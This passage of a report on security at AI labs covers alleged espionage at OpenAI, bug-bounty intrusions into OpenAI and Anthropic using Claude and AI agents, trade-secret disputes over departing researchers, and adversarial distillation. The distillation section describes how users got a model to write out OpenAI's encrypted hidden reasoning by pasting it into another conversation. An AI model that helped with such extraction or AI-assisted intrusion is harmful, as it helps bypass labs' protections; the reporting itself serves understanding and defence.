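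His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that he is charged under a recording law, not with acting as a foreign agent. The defence has since described him as a tinkerer whose curiosity went too far, and says the government has produced no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence.

Officials claimed much more than the charge alleges. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* quotes FBI director Kash Patel as saying that Alfozan allegedly hid the recorder to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's superintelligence technology. Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that prosecutors told the court in November they were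 "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government.

Judge Alex Tse had refused bail on 19 October because he saw a significant risk that Alfozan would flee. Prosecutors had said that Alfozan, his wife and another relative held one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, and Pernik replied that they had booked the trip before the case began. On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

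### Hacktron at OpenAI

Hacktron, a small security company, started with no inside access to OpenAI. Three of its researchers, working in India, were looking for flaws under a "bug bounty", in which a company pays outsiders to find and report security problems. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that they also hoped OpenAI would give them one of its more capable cyber models with fewer restrictions. They used Anthropic's Claude models to find and exploit a flaw in the software that an outside supplier provided for OpenAI's user forum.

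From the forum, the researchers could get into the ChatGPT accounts of some of its users, including OpenAI employees, and read their conversations. Some employees had connected their accounts to other services, such as internal email, which the researchers said they could also have opened. Through one employee's account they reached OpenAI's internal code on GitHub, which Hacktron says included the company's shared monorepo. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said the repository held OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets" (Deutscher, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*). OpenAI denies that the repository contains critical details of its models, and Hacktron has not claimed to have reached any weights.

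Hacktron told OpenAI about the problem roughly three hours after the researchers got into the forum, and OpenAI fixed it within 14 hours. OpenAI later thanked them publicly and said it had cancelled the affected logins and reduced what a forum login could access. Infobae reports that the reward was $6,500. OpenAI has not accused Hacktron of breaking its rules, and no criminal case has followed.

Deutscher dates the break-in to 23 and 24 June, while CBS News says late July. July is almost certainly right, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in late July and both accounts say the researchers succeeded only after that release.

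The operation took less than 72 hours and cost under $3,000 in AI use. Its budget and duration are close to the second of RAND's five attacker capacities, an individual professional with up to $10,000 and several weeks. The comparison slightly overstates what ordinary attackers could do, since the $3,000 excludes wages and the three men had already found ways into products from Apple, Google and Microsoft. Still, an attack far below the level of an intelligence agency reached the repository where OpenAI keeps most of its code.

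AI help was a large part of the reason. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three, estimated that the job would have taken him two to three months alone and without Claude. The three spent three days on it, or nine days of labour, so by his estimate the models cut the work to between a seventh and a tenth. He thought newer models could cut the time to less than a day. His company sells this kind of expertise and benefits if people think such attacks are getting easier. But the team had tried and failed to exploit the same flaw with the older Claude Opus 4.8, which gives his claim some support.

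### Cathedral at Anthropic

The last of the five intrusions, in October 2026, began in the business software that Anthropic uses for jobs such as sales and personnel. Researchers at Cathedral Systems, a young security firm whose founders had worked for DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, tried to break in from outside for a few days and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' products, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

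Besides the Slack messages about models, Cathedral says it reached meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers. Anthropic confirms only that Cathedral entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems and saw some customers' and partners' contact and account details. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

The two also disagree about how the intrusion came to light. Cathedral reported it through Anthropic's bug bounty programme. Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before the report, and it shut off the access the same day. If so, Anthropic did better than Google did with Ding, although Infobae notes that Cathedral still had time to read salaries and transcripts. Anthropic also says it has no sign that anyone else used the flaws, and that it informed federal officials.

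Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of breaking the bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to a minimum. Both have something to gain, since Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and Cathedral sells security services to companies and the US government. OpenAI announced a partnership with Cathedral soon afterwards.

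Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition and a more independent judge, examined the findings at the Washington Post's request. He said that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better. He also said that connecting outside suppliers' programs is a huge problem for any company. Stamos could assess the flaws and how much access they gave, but his comments don't settle whether Cathedral broke the rules. Neither side has announced legal action.

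### Did anyone reach the weights?

The table compares what people reached, or allegedly reached, in the five cases. The entries for Alfozan are allegations.

| Asset | OpenAI, 2023 | Ding | Alfozan | Hacktron | Cathedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No sign of it | Not among the stolen secrets | No indication, OpenAI said in October | None claimed | No, says Anthropic |
| Code | No sign of it | Details of data-centre software | No indication, OpenAI said in October | Monorepo | No, says Anthropic |
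| Pre-training data | None reported | Not among the stolen secrets | None alleged | None reported | None reported |
| Know-how in documents, messages or talk | Staff messages, with GPT-4 details according to Reuters | Over 2,000 pages of designs and other documents | Dozens of recorded meetings, a photographed document | Employees' ChatGPT conversations | Meeting transcripts and Slack messages, says Cathedral |

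Every column of the table includes know-how, one clearly includes code, and none includes weights. No company, prosecutor or court has publicly reported the theft of a closed frontier model's weights from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and sent the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody leaked the weights by posting a download link on the message board 4chan. The leaker didn't have to break into anything, because Meta had already let copies leave the company. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on an ordinary portable disk.

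The French company Mistral had a similar problem in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. Both incidents show that a lab has less control over a model once another organisation holds a copy, but they are little evidence of how hard it is to take weights from a lab's own servers.

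To explain the pattern in the recent cases, Infobae describes each lab as two companies, one that builds the model behind strong defences and another that pays salaries and uses Slack like any other business. The distinction is useful, but Infobae goes too far in concluding that the first company's defences stopped the intrusions by Hacktron and Cathedral and the alleged bugging. Hacktron reached the code, which belongs to the part that builds the models. Defences can stop an attack only if someone tries to get through them, and neither Hacktron nor Cathedral has reported an attempt to copy the weights. A recorder in a meeting room could not have captured them. Ding's stolen files concerned the machines that run Google's models, and the 2023 hacker may have been content with the messages.

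A further difficulty is that the public hears of a theft only if the lab detects it and somebody then reveals it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, that a lab would detect such a theft half the time, and that the public would hear about 30 per cent of the detected ones. The chance that a theft becomes public is then 15 per cent (0.5 × 0.3). After years without any such news, the probability that a theft has happened falls only from 20 per cent to about 17.5 per cent:

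(0.2 × 0.85) / (0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8) ≈ 0.175

If labs detected 90 per cent of thefts and 80 per cent of those became public, the same absence of news would lower the figure to about 6.5 per cent. These numbers are all invented, but they show that the strength of this evidence depends on how good labs are at detecting thefts and how willing people are to disclose them.

The five cases are not encouraging on either point. Google took a year and a half to notice that an employee was copying files. OpenAI kept the 2023 intrusion from the public, and its staff found the recorder only after somebody had allegedly taped meetings for weeks. Hacktron and Cathedral came forward because they wanted credit, rewards or customers, whereas a foreign intelligence service would want to stay hidden. Only Anthropic says it noticed an intruder during the intrusion, though only in part.

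Security specialists tend to assume that there are more cases than have been found. Randy Watt, who runs a firm that assesses security threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." He gave no basis for the number, and his firm profits from such worries. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, made the more modest claim to Axios in 2024 that insider theft is hard to catch unless a company films its employees constantly or searches them whenever they leave the building.

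A lack of reported thefts is probably stronger evidence that none happened for weights than for any other asset. Weights are large, so a lab has a better chance of noticing that someone has copied them, and a thief who sold or posted a leading model would soon reveal the theft. But a state that copied the weights slowly and ran the model only for its own purposes might leave no public trace. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence for know-how, because a lab has little chance of noticing that somebody has photographed a page or repeated what they heard in a meeting. The known cases therefore probably understate the loss of know-how more than the loss of weights.

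## What happens when a researcher joins a rival?

When an engineer moves from one AI lab to another, her old employer can close her accounts and take back her laptop, but she still remembers what she learned there. American law forbids her to use some of that knowledge and protects her freedom to use the rest, though the boundary, fairly clear for files, is much less clear for ideas.

A departing employee may not take confidential files. Her contract almost always forbids it, and copying them can be unlawful even if she never opens them again. She may still use her general skill and experience, including what she learned at her old employer's expense, because otherwise she could hardly work in the field again.

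A remembered training method falls somewhere in between. Suppose a researcher has spent a year testing schedules for the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step of training, and she remembers the one that worked best. Memorising a trade secret doesn't generally give her the right to use it. In 2008, for example, the Supreme Court of Ohio held that a client list could still be a trade secret even though a former employee had only memorised it. If she types the old schedule into her new employer's configuration file, she is probably misusing a trade secret. But she has also developed a feel for which schedules are worth trying, and she can't avoid using it. If her next search starts close to the best schedule, neither she nor a judge could easily tell how much of that came from skill rather than from remembering the old one.

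| What she takes | Example | Usual position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| A file | Training code on a personal drive | She may not take it |
| An exact detail from memory | The proportions of ten kinds of training text | It can still be a trade secret |
| A judgement formed by secret experiments | A sense that one method isn't worth testing | Unclear, and hard to separate from experience |
| General skill | Finding out why a training run has stalled | She may use it |

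### What makes something a trade secret?

Companies can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law of 2016, or under state laws that largely match it. As the National Law Review explains, both protect information only if it has economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Proper means include reverse engineering, so a rival that works out a technique by studying a product does not violate these laws. Google cannot claim the basic design of the transformer as a trade secret, however valuable it is, because its researchers published it.

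How much a lab must do to meet the reasonable-efforts requirement depends on the facts. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li gives a typical list of measures: background checks, security training that ends with a test, encrypted disks, a security team and a confidentiality agreement for every employee. It also describes Li as one of about 20 early engineers, with access to components across the company's entire technology. Such broad access would be hard to avoid in a team that small.

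A company therefore doesn't lose legal protection just because many employees have access to its secrets. The jury that convicted Linwei Ding had to accept that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, although his job gave him access to confidential material. But wide access does give a defendant an argument. A lawyer for a former OpenAI employee might ask why everyone with access to the shared repository could look up a training method if it was so valuable. OpenAI could point to its logins, its contracts and the separate repositories where it says it keeps much of its most sensitive work. Compartments would help its case, since a short list of authorised people is good evidence that it treated a project as secret.

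Staff can also weaken the company's position unintentionally. The National Law Review warns that confidential material may lose its protected status if employees paste it into public AI tools and the company can't show that it took reasonable steps to prevent this.

### California and London

A lab in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, can't avoid arguments about what a former employee remembers by barring her from working for a rival. The state has treated non-compete agreements as void since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business, and since 2024 the ban has explicitly covered agreements signed elsewhere.

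California's courts also reject the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which some other states accept. Under it, a company can argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to her old one that she is bound to use the company's secrets. In 1995 a federal appeals court in Chicago used this reasoning to uphold an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker for several months. Tishler (2026), a lawyer who works on such disputes, explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that a California court rejected the doctrine in 2002 because it would in effect turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes. He adds that in California a person does not misappropriate a trade secret merely by possessing it, or because she might use it later.

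English courts can enforce a non-compete against Google DeepMind's London staff if it is no broader than needed to protect a legitimate business interest. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had used non-competes of six months for some UK staff and up to a year for some senior researchers, and that it paid them during that time. Google said it used such clauses selectively.

Suppose a researcher has to wait a year before joining a rival. If methods keep improving at their past rate, the ones she remembers will by then need nearly three times as much computation as the newest to get the same result. Her knowledge of which experiments failed may stay useful for longer. The wait is also hard on her, because she falls behind while her future colleagues keep working. In California, she could join a competitor within days of resigning.

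### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Li joined xAI in February 2024, the year he finished his doctorate at Stanford, and helped develop and train its model, Grok. According to xAI, he sold company shares twice in 2025, receiving more than $4.7 million on 23 July and another $2.2 million two days later.

xAI alleges that on 25 July, the day the second payment arrived, Li copied confidential material from his work laptop to storage he controlled. It says he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that the accusation covers the "entire code base". He had already accepted a job at OpenAI that was to begin on 19 August. On 28 July he resigned, and on his last day, 1 August, he signed a certificate saying that he had returned everything.

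xAI found out on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software meant to detect data leaving its systems. That was 17 days after the alleged copying, much faster than Google was with Ding, but ten days after Li had left. xAI says his certificate persuaded it to let him leave without further investigation. If it had checked his recent transfers as soon as he resigned, it would have had four days to confront him while he was still an employee.

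The share sale may matter too, since someone who has just sold $7 million of stock has less to lose. xAI points to the timing, which suggests a motive but doesn't prove one.

According to the complaint, Li met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August with his own criminal defence lawyer present. xAI says he admitted, aloud and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken the files and tried to hide it. On 18 August he signed an agreement to let investigators search his devices and accounts. xAI then found that he hadn't supplied the password for the most important account, a password he had changed on the day xAI's first letter reached him. His lawyer said Li didn't remember it. xAI sued on 28 August.

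All of this is xAI's account. Li did not respond to a newspaper's request for comment, according to The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets*. At a hearing on 2 September, his lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a restraining order, but worried that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself in a potential criminal case.

Judge Rita Lin found enough evidence for a temporary order, which requires less proof than winning at trial. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) required Li to hand over his devices for examination, though he could object on grounds of self-incrimination. It also barred him from any generative AI role at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he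 no longer had its confidential information. For Li, this worked much like a non-compete, but it rested on evidence that he had taken files and would end once they were gone. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer, according to Tishler.

### Why xAI lost against OpenAI

On 24 September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI as well. It pointed to eight engineers and executives who had left for OpenAI in quick succession, and alleged that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code and other confidential material. Several of the eight had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI replied that the complaint failed to allege that OpenAI had received or used any of xAI's secrets, according to a summary by its lawyers (Munger, Tolles & Olson, 2025).

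Judge Lin, who was also hearing this case, agreed in February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026). At this stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Lin thought the complaint described what employees did before they joined OpenAI, but included no facts suggesting that OpenAI had told them to do it or had used the material.

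The earlier order against Li had made xAI's task harder. Because he never started work at OpenAI, xAI couldn't plausibly claim that he had used its secrets there. Tishler thinks the order was probably necessary anyway. For xAI it surely was, because keeping the code from a competitor mattered more than having a stronger lawsuit later.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence from other litigation, but she refused on the grounds that it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

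The new complaint focused on Li's job interview. OpenAI had asked him to present a past project, and he prepared slides on how xAI had trained Grok 4. xAI said the slides described its training recipes, which methods had worked best and the problems it had run into. The opening slide included the words "confidential material", and OpenAI's interviewers specialized in the same kind of training.

Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to amend the complaint. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* says that asking a candidate about earlier work is routine in hiring, and that almost any employer could be sued if that alone counted as encouraging theft. The court also found that the complaint didn't make clear how much detail Li gave, or whether he showed the slides at all. Even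 if the interviewers saw the word "confidential", the court reasoned, they could have thought it referred to Li's agreement with OpenAI to keep his application private.

Judge Lin added that xAI would have lost even if OpenAI had known it was hearing secrets, because xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received them. Under the federal law, a company is liable only if it acquires, discloses or uses a secret, and Lin read "acquire" to require some active step beyond listening to a candidate who volunteers it.

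The ruling means that xAI couldn't describe, before seeing any of OpenAI's records, facts that would make OpenAI responsible. It doesn't establish that OpenAI learned nothing from Li. The reasoning gives a lab considerable latitude to benefit from an indiscreet candidate, as long as the lab doesn't ask for secrets or knowingly use one. Lin contrasted the slides with a document in an earlier case whose cover identified it as the biotechnology company Genentech's and marked it "Internal Only". This suggests that a lab can take the easy precaution of putting its own name beside the word "confidential", which makes it harder for a rival to claim that it misunderstood.

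### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, concerns consumer hardware rather than AI models, but unlike xAI's suit, it makes allegations against a senior OpenAI executive. Fortune (2026) reports that Apple accuses Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer and a former Apple vice president, of using Apple's confidential code names in recruiting and telling candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews. Apple also accuses another former employee, Chang Liu, of downloading dozens of confidential files.

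OpenAI denies wrongdoing. In *Apple is getting this wrong*, the company says that Apple employees asked Liu for help finding information after he left, and that Apple often fails to shut off former employees' access. If that is true, Apple had a problem with a basic access control. In Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said that hiring hundreds of Apple's staff is lawful in California, but that it would be a problem for OpenAI if they had brought documents that it was using.

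On 14 October Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues and agreed to copy the contents of 14 employees' devices for examination, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*. The promise isn't an admission, and no court has decided whether OpenAI used the alleged secrets.

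Hours before the hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation. It said that an employee who had moved from Apple to OpenAI and back had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts, and had presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that its policies forbid the use of former employers' secrets. Together, the accusations suggest that the practice of taking files to a new employer is not limited to one company.

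### Traces in a finished model

If xAI's case had gone further, the company would have had to show that OpenAI used what Li took. In older industries, theft is often evident from the finished product. According to Mondaq, a court let the software company Autodesk pursue its case against a competitor whose program had the same oddities and bugs as Autodesk's, because only wholesale copying was likely to have produced them.

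A stolen training method leaves less evidence. If a lab steals better proportions for mixing its pre-training data, its next model may do better on tests, but so would a model trained on more chips, with cleaner text or with a different method of the lab's own. Nobody can work out the proportions from the model's answers. Even the people who build large models can't fully explain how they produce a given output, as Mondaq points out, so an outsider is unlikely to be able to trace one ability to one stolen file.

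Judges sometimes treat a rival's fast progress as evidence of theft. WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued a former chief executive who had allegedly copied its code and started a competitor called AllRide. An expert testified that AllRide could not have independently developed the driving abilities it showed only ten weeks after another defendant left WeRide. AllRide had also put its radar on the front centre of the roof, an unusual position that matched WeRide's design. In 2019 the court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction.

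Speed is weaker evidence of theft among AI labs, which often match each other's new abilities within months because they read the same papers, use similar chips and hire from the same pool of people. A rival that already employs hundreds of experts can also offer an innocent explanation that a ten-week-old company can't.

The accused lab may hold better evidence. If its configuration files contained the same twenty digits as a competitor's, and its records showed that the digits appeared the week a new employee arrived, coincidence would be hard to believe. But a company normally sees such records only after its complaint survives a motion to dismiss, and xAI's didn't. A lab could also plant harmless quirks in its own code, much like canary traps, but a careful thief could use an AI tool to rewrite the code and remove them.

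### Does moving between companies help innovation?

Many economists and legal scholars think California has gained from letting employees leave for rivals, although lawsuits present departing staff as a danger. The best-known argument comes from the law professor Ronald Gilson, who in 1999 compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, where Massachusetts law allowed non-competes. Both had thriving electronics industries in the 1970s, but Silicon Valley later pulled well ahead. Others had credited its culture of job-hopping. Gilson thought that culture depended on California's ban on non-competes, because employees who changed jobs spread what they knew and no single company could stop them. He argued that companies all did better when none of them could restrain their staff, even though each would have liked to restrain its own.

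Gilson compared the laws and histories of two regions that also differed in many other ways. For a sharper test, Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used monthly US survey data to track college-educated men in the computer industry. In 2006 they reported that those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 per cent more often than the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved at similar rates, which points to a statewide cause such as the law. But Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than people in other states, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

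Michigan lifted its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform, which created a natural experiment. In a 2009 paper, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patent records to see when inventors changed employers. They found that mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 per cent relative to states that still refused to enforce the agreements. The fall was steepest among inventors with narrow specialisms, a group that would include many AI researchers.

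Less movement could reduce innovation or increase it, since companies might invest more if they could keep their staff. A 2023 study by Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei compared states that changed how readily their courts enforced non-competes. It found that a typical move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16 to 19 per cent over ten years. Patents are an awkward measure of innovation at AI labs, however, because a company has to publish an invention to patent it, and the labs don't patent the methods they most want to hide.

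Other research partly supports the companies. The economist Jessica Jeffers found that when states made non-competes easier to enforce, established firms in knowledge-intensive industries invested more in equipment, but fewer new firms started. Stricter enforcement may therefore help a large lab but make it harder for its engineers to start their own company.

When researchers change labs, they can save their new employers from repeating work, but they can also weaken the incentive to do that work first. Suppose, as an invented example, that an experiment costs $20 million, five labs want the result, and having it before the others is worth $3 million a month. If each lab runs the experiment in secret, together they spend $100 million on the same result. If one lab runs it and researchers carry the result to the rest, the group saves $80 million. But a lab that expects to lose the secret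 after six months gains only $18 million from its head start, less than the experiment costs, and might not run it. It would run the experiment if it expected a two-year head start, worth $72 million. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly people move and how much a lab still gains from a discovery after its rivals have it.

There is little data on researchers moving between AI labs. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses career data, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. For moves between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire also estimated that Anthropic kept about 80 per cent of new employees for two years and OpenAI 67 per cent, though not everyone who left joined a competitor. These figures don't measure what recruits revealed to their new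 employers or whether anyone's research suffered.

Where a lab can't forbid its researchers to leave, it can pay them to stay. The San Francisco Standard reported in 2025 that some offers to AI researchers had reached nine figures, spread over several years. A competitor that offers this much may be paying for the researcher's knowledge of which experiments worked as well as her talent. In California, it can legally hire her for her experience as long as she leaves the files behind and it doesn't knowingly use her old employer's secrets.

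## Can a rival copy a model without stealing it?

A rival can learn from a lab's model by using it, without hiring anyone from the lab or breaking into its systems. The method is distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Labs often distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. OpenAI's post *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) defines "adversarial distillation" as systematic copying without permission.

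### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing computer programs. It collects 100,000 broken programs, sends each one to a stronger model with a request to fix it, and saves the answers. It can run the repaired programs and throw out any that still fail. Then it takes its own model, which has already been through pre-training, and trains it to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time. For a prompt x and a saved answer with the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces this sum:

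−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Each p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, but only 0.11 if it is 0.9. After many examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

In the distillation method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, a student model is trained on the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible answer. A customer of a commercial service normally sees only the words the model produces. Each answer therefore provides less information for training, so a rival needs more of them.

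The teacher can also score several of the student's answers against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of using Claude this way. The student learns to write the kind of answer the teacher scores highly, without having to copy the teacher's wording.

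### What does the student learn?

A model trained on another model's answers mainly learns how that model behaves on the kinds of task the rival asked about. In a 2023 paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained openly available models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of these models' outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without much of its knowledge. On more targeted tests, they had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered heavily.

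DeepSeek came much closer to copying a model in January 2025, when it distilled its own reasoning model, R1. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of which included R1's full reasoning. The distilled model scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, against 79.8 per cent for R1, which is about twenty times its size. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples scored 47 per cent. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 per cent. The examples were rich in mathematics, so the larger distilled model may have been further behind R1 in other subjects.

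*Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, examines how much a student model gains from seeing a teacher model's reasoning. OpenAI trained two copies of one pretrained student on the teacher's work. One saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw what a customer sees, including summaries of that reasoning. The tasks were programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The copy with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when the students could use the most computation tested, and the other copy did better when they had less. OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skills, but the results also suggest that a rival can learn a good deal without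 seeing it.

Ordinary distillation doesn't give the rival any of the teacher's weights. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a different method, sending carefully chosen requests, to recover one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. One layer isn't enough to make a working model, and OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make this kind of recovery harder.

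The rival also doesn't get the training recipe or the broad knowledge that comes from pre-training. If each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's best-known accusation would total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 900 times as many. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects measures against distillation to affect updates that rely on post-training. He expects limits on computing power to have more effect on the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

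### What OpenAI and Anthropic allege

OpenAI's dispute with DeepSeek became public in late January 2025, days after R1's release. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but gave no details. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in autumn 2024, and believed they might be linked to DeepSeek. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said there was "substantial evidence" but published none.

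OpenAI repeated the charge to a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, Computer Weekly reported. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, according to the legal website Just Security. Yusuf Mahmood, a witness from an advocacy group, went further in written testimony to the same committee in April, saying DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited DeepSeek's own account of using external data to improve R1, but that account doesn't establish that the data came from OpenAI's models.

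When Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They accepted that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, found the denial plausible but couldn't be certain. Other groups' attempts to repeat the work suggested to him that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

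In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies | Account data that led to specific researchers |
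| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools and computers, coding, vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools | Account data, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

Accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which wouldn't look unusual for a busy programmer. Anthropic says it noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

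The number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek is small given the publicity it received. It is less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1, and some of the exchanges were for grading. Anthropic described its evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. It also argued that distillation strengthens the case for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

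In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) among the developers responsible. Reuters gave that figure in an article that The Business Times published as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The total is twelve times February's, but it covers other companies, so it doesn't show that any one company's use grew that much.

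OpenAI's post of 30 September concerned its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI encrypts this reasoning and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request so that the model can continue. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that some users copied the encrypted block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to write it out. They didn't have to break the encryption because the model could read the block.

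OpenAI first saw this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, and it later found similar prompts from over 15,000 users. It says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot but gave no technical evidence. OpenAI also didn't say how many attempts succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

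Independent researchers had confirmed that the method worked when they tested OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's services in early July. They found that a company's weaker model would write out its stronger model's encrypted reasoning. Anthropic has also accused Moonshot of recovering Claude's reasoning this way, which gives OpenAI's attribution some support, though Anthropic, like OpenAI, competes with Moonshot.

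In July, Moonshot denied that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model, telling a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the architecture. That denial doesn't answer the September accusations, and Moonshot did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment in November. DeepSeek and MiniMax don't appear to have answered Anthropic's February figures in detail.

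### The US government takes a position

In an April 2026 memo quoted by the security association ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts in an industrial-scale campaign to extract American models' abilities. The memo made the labs' complaint official policy. TechRadar reported that the State Department then sent a cable telling American diplomats to raise the subject with foreign governments and mentioning DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations.

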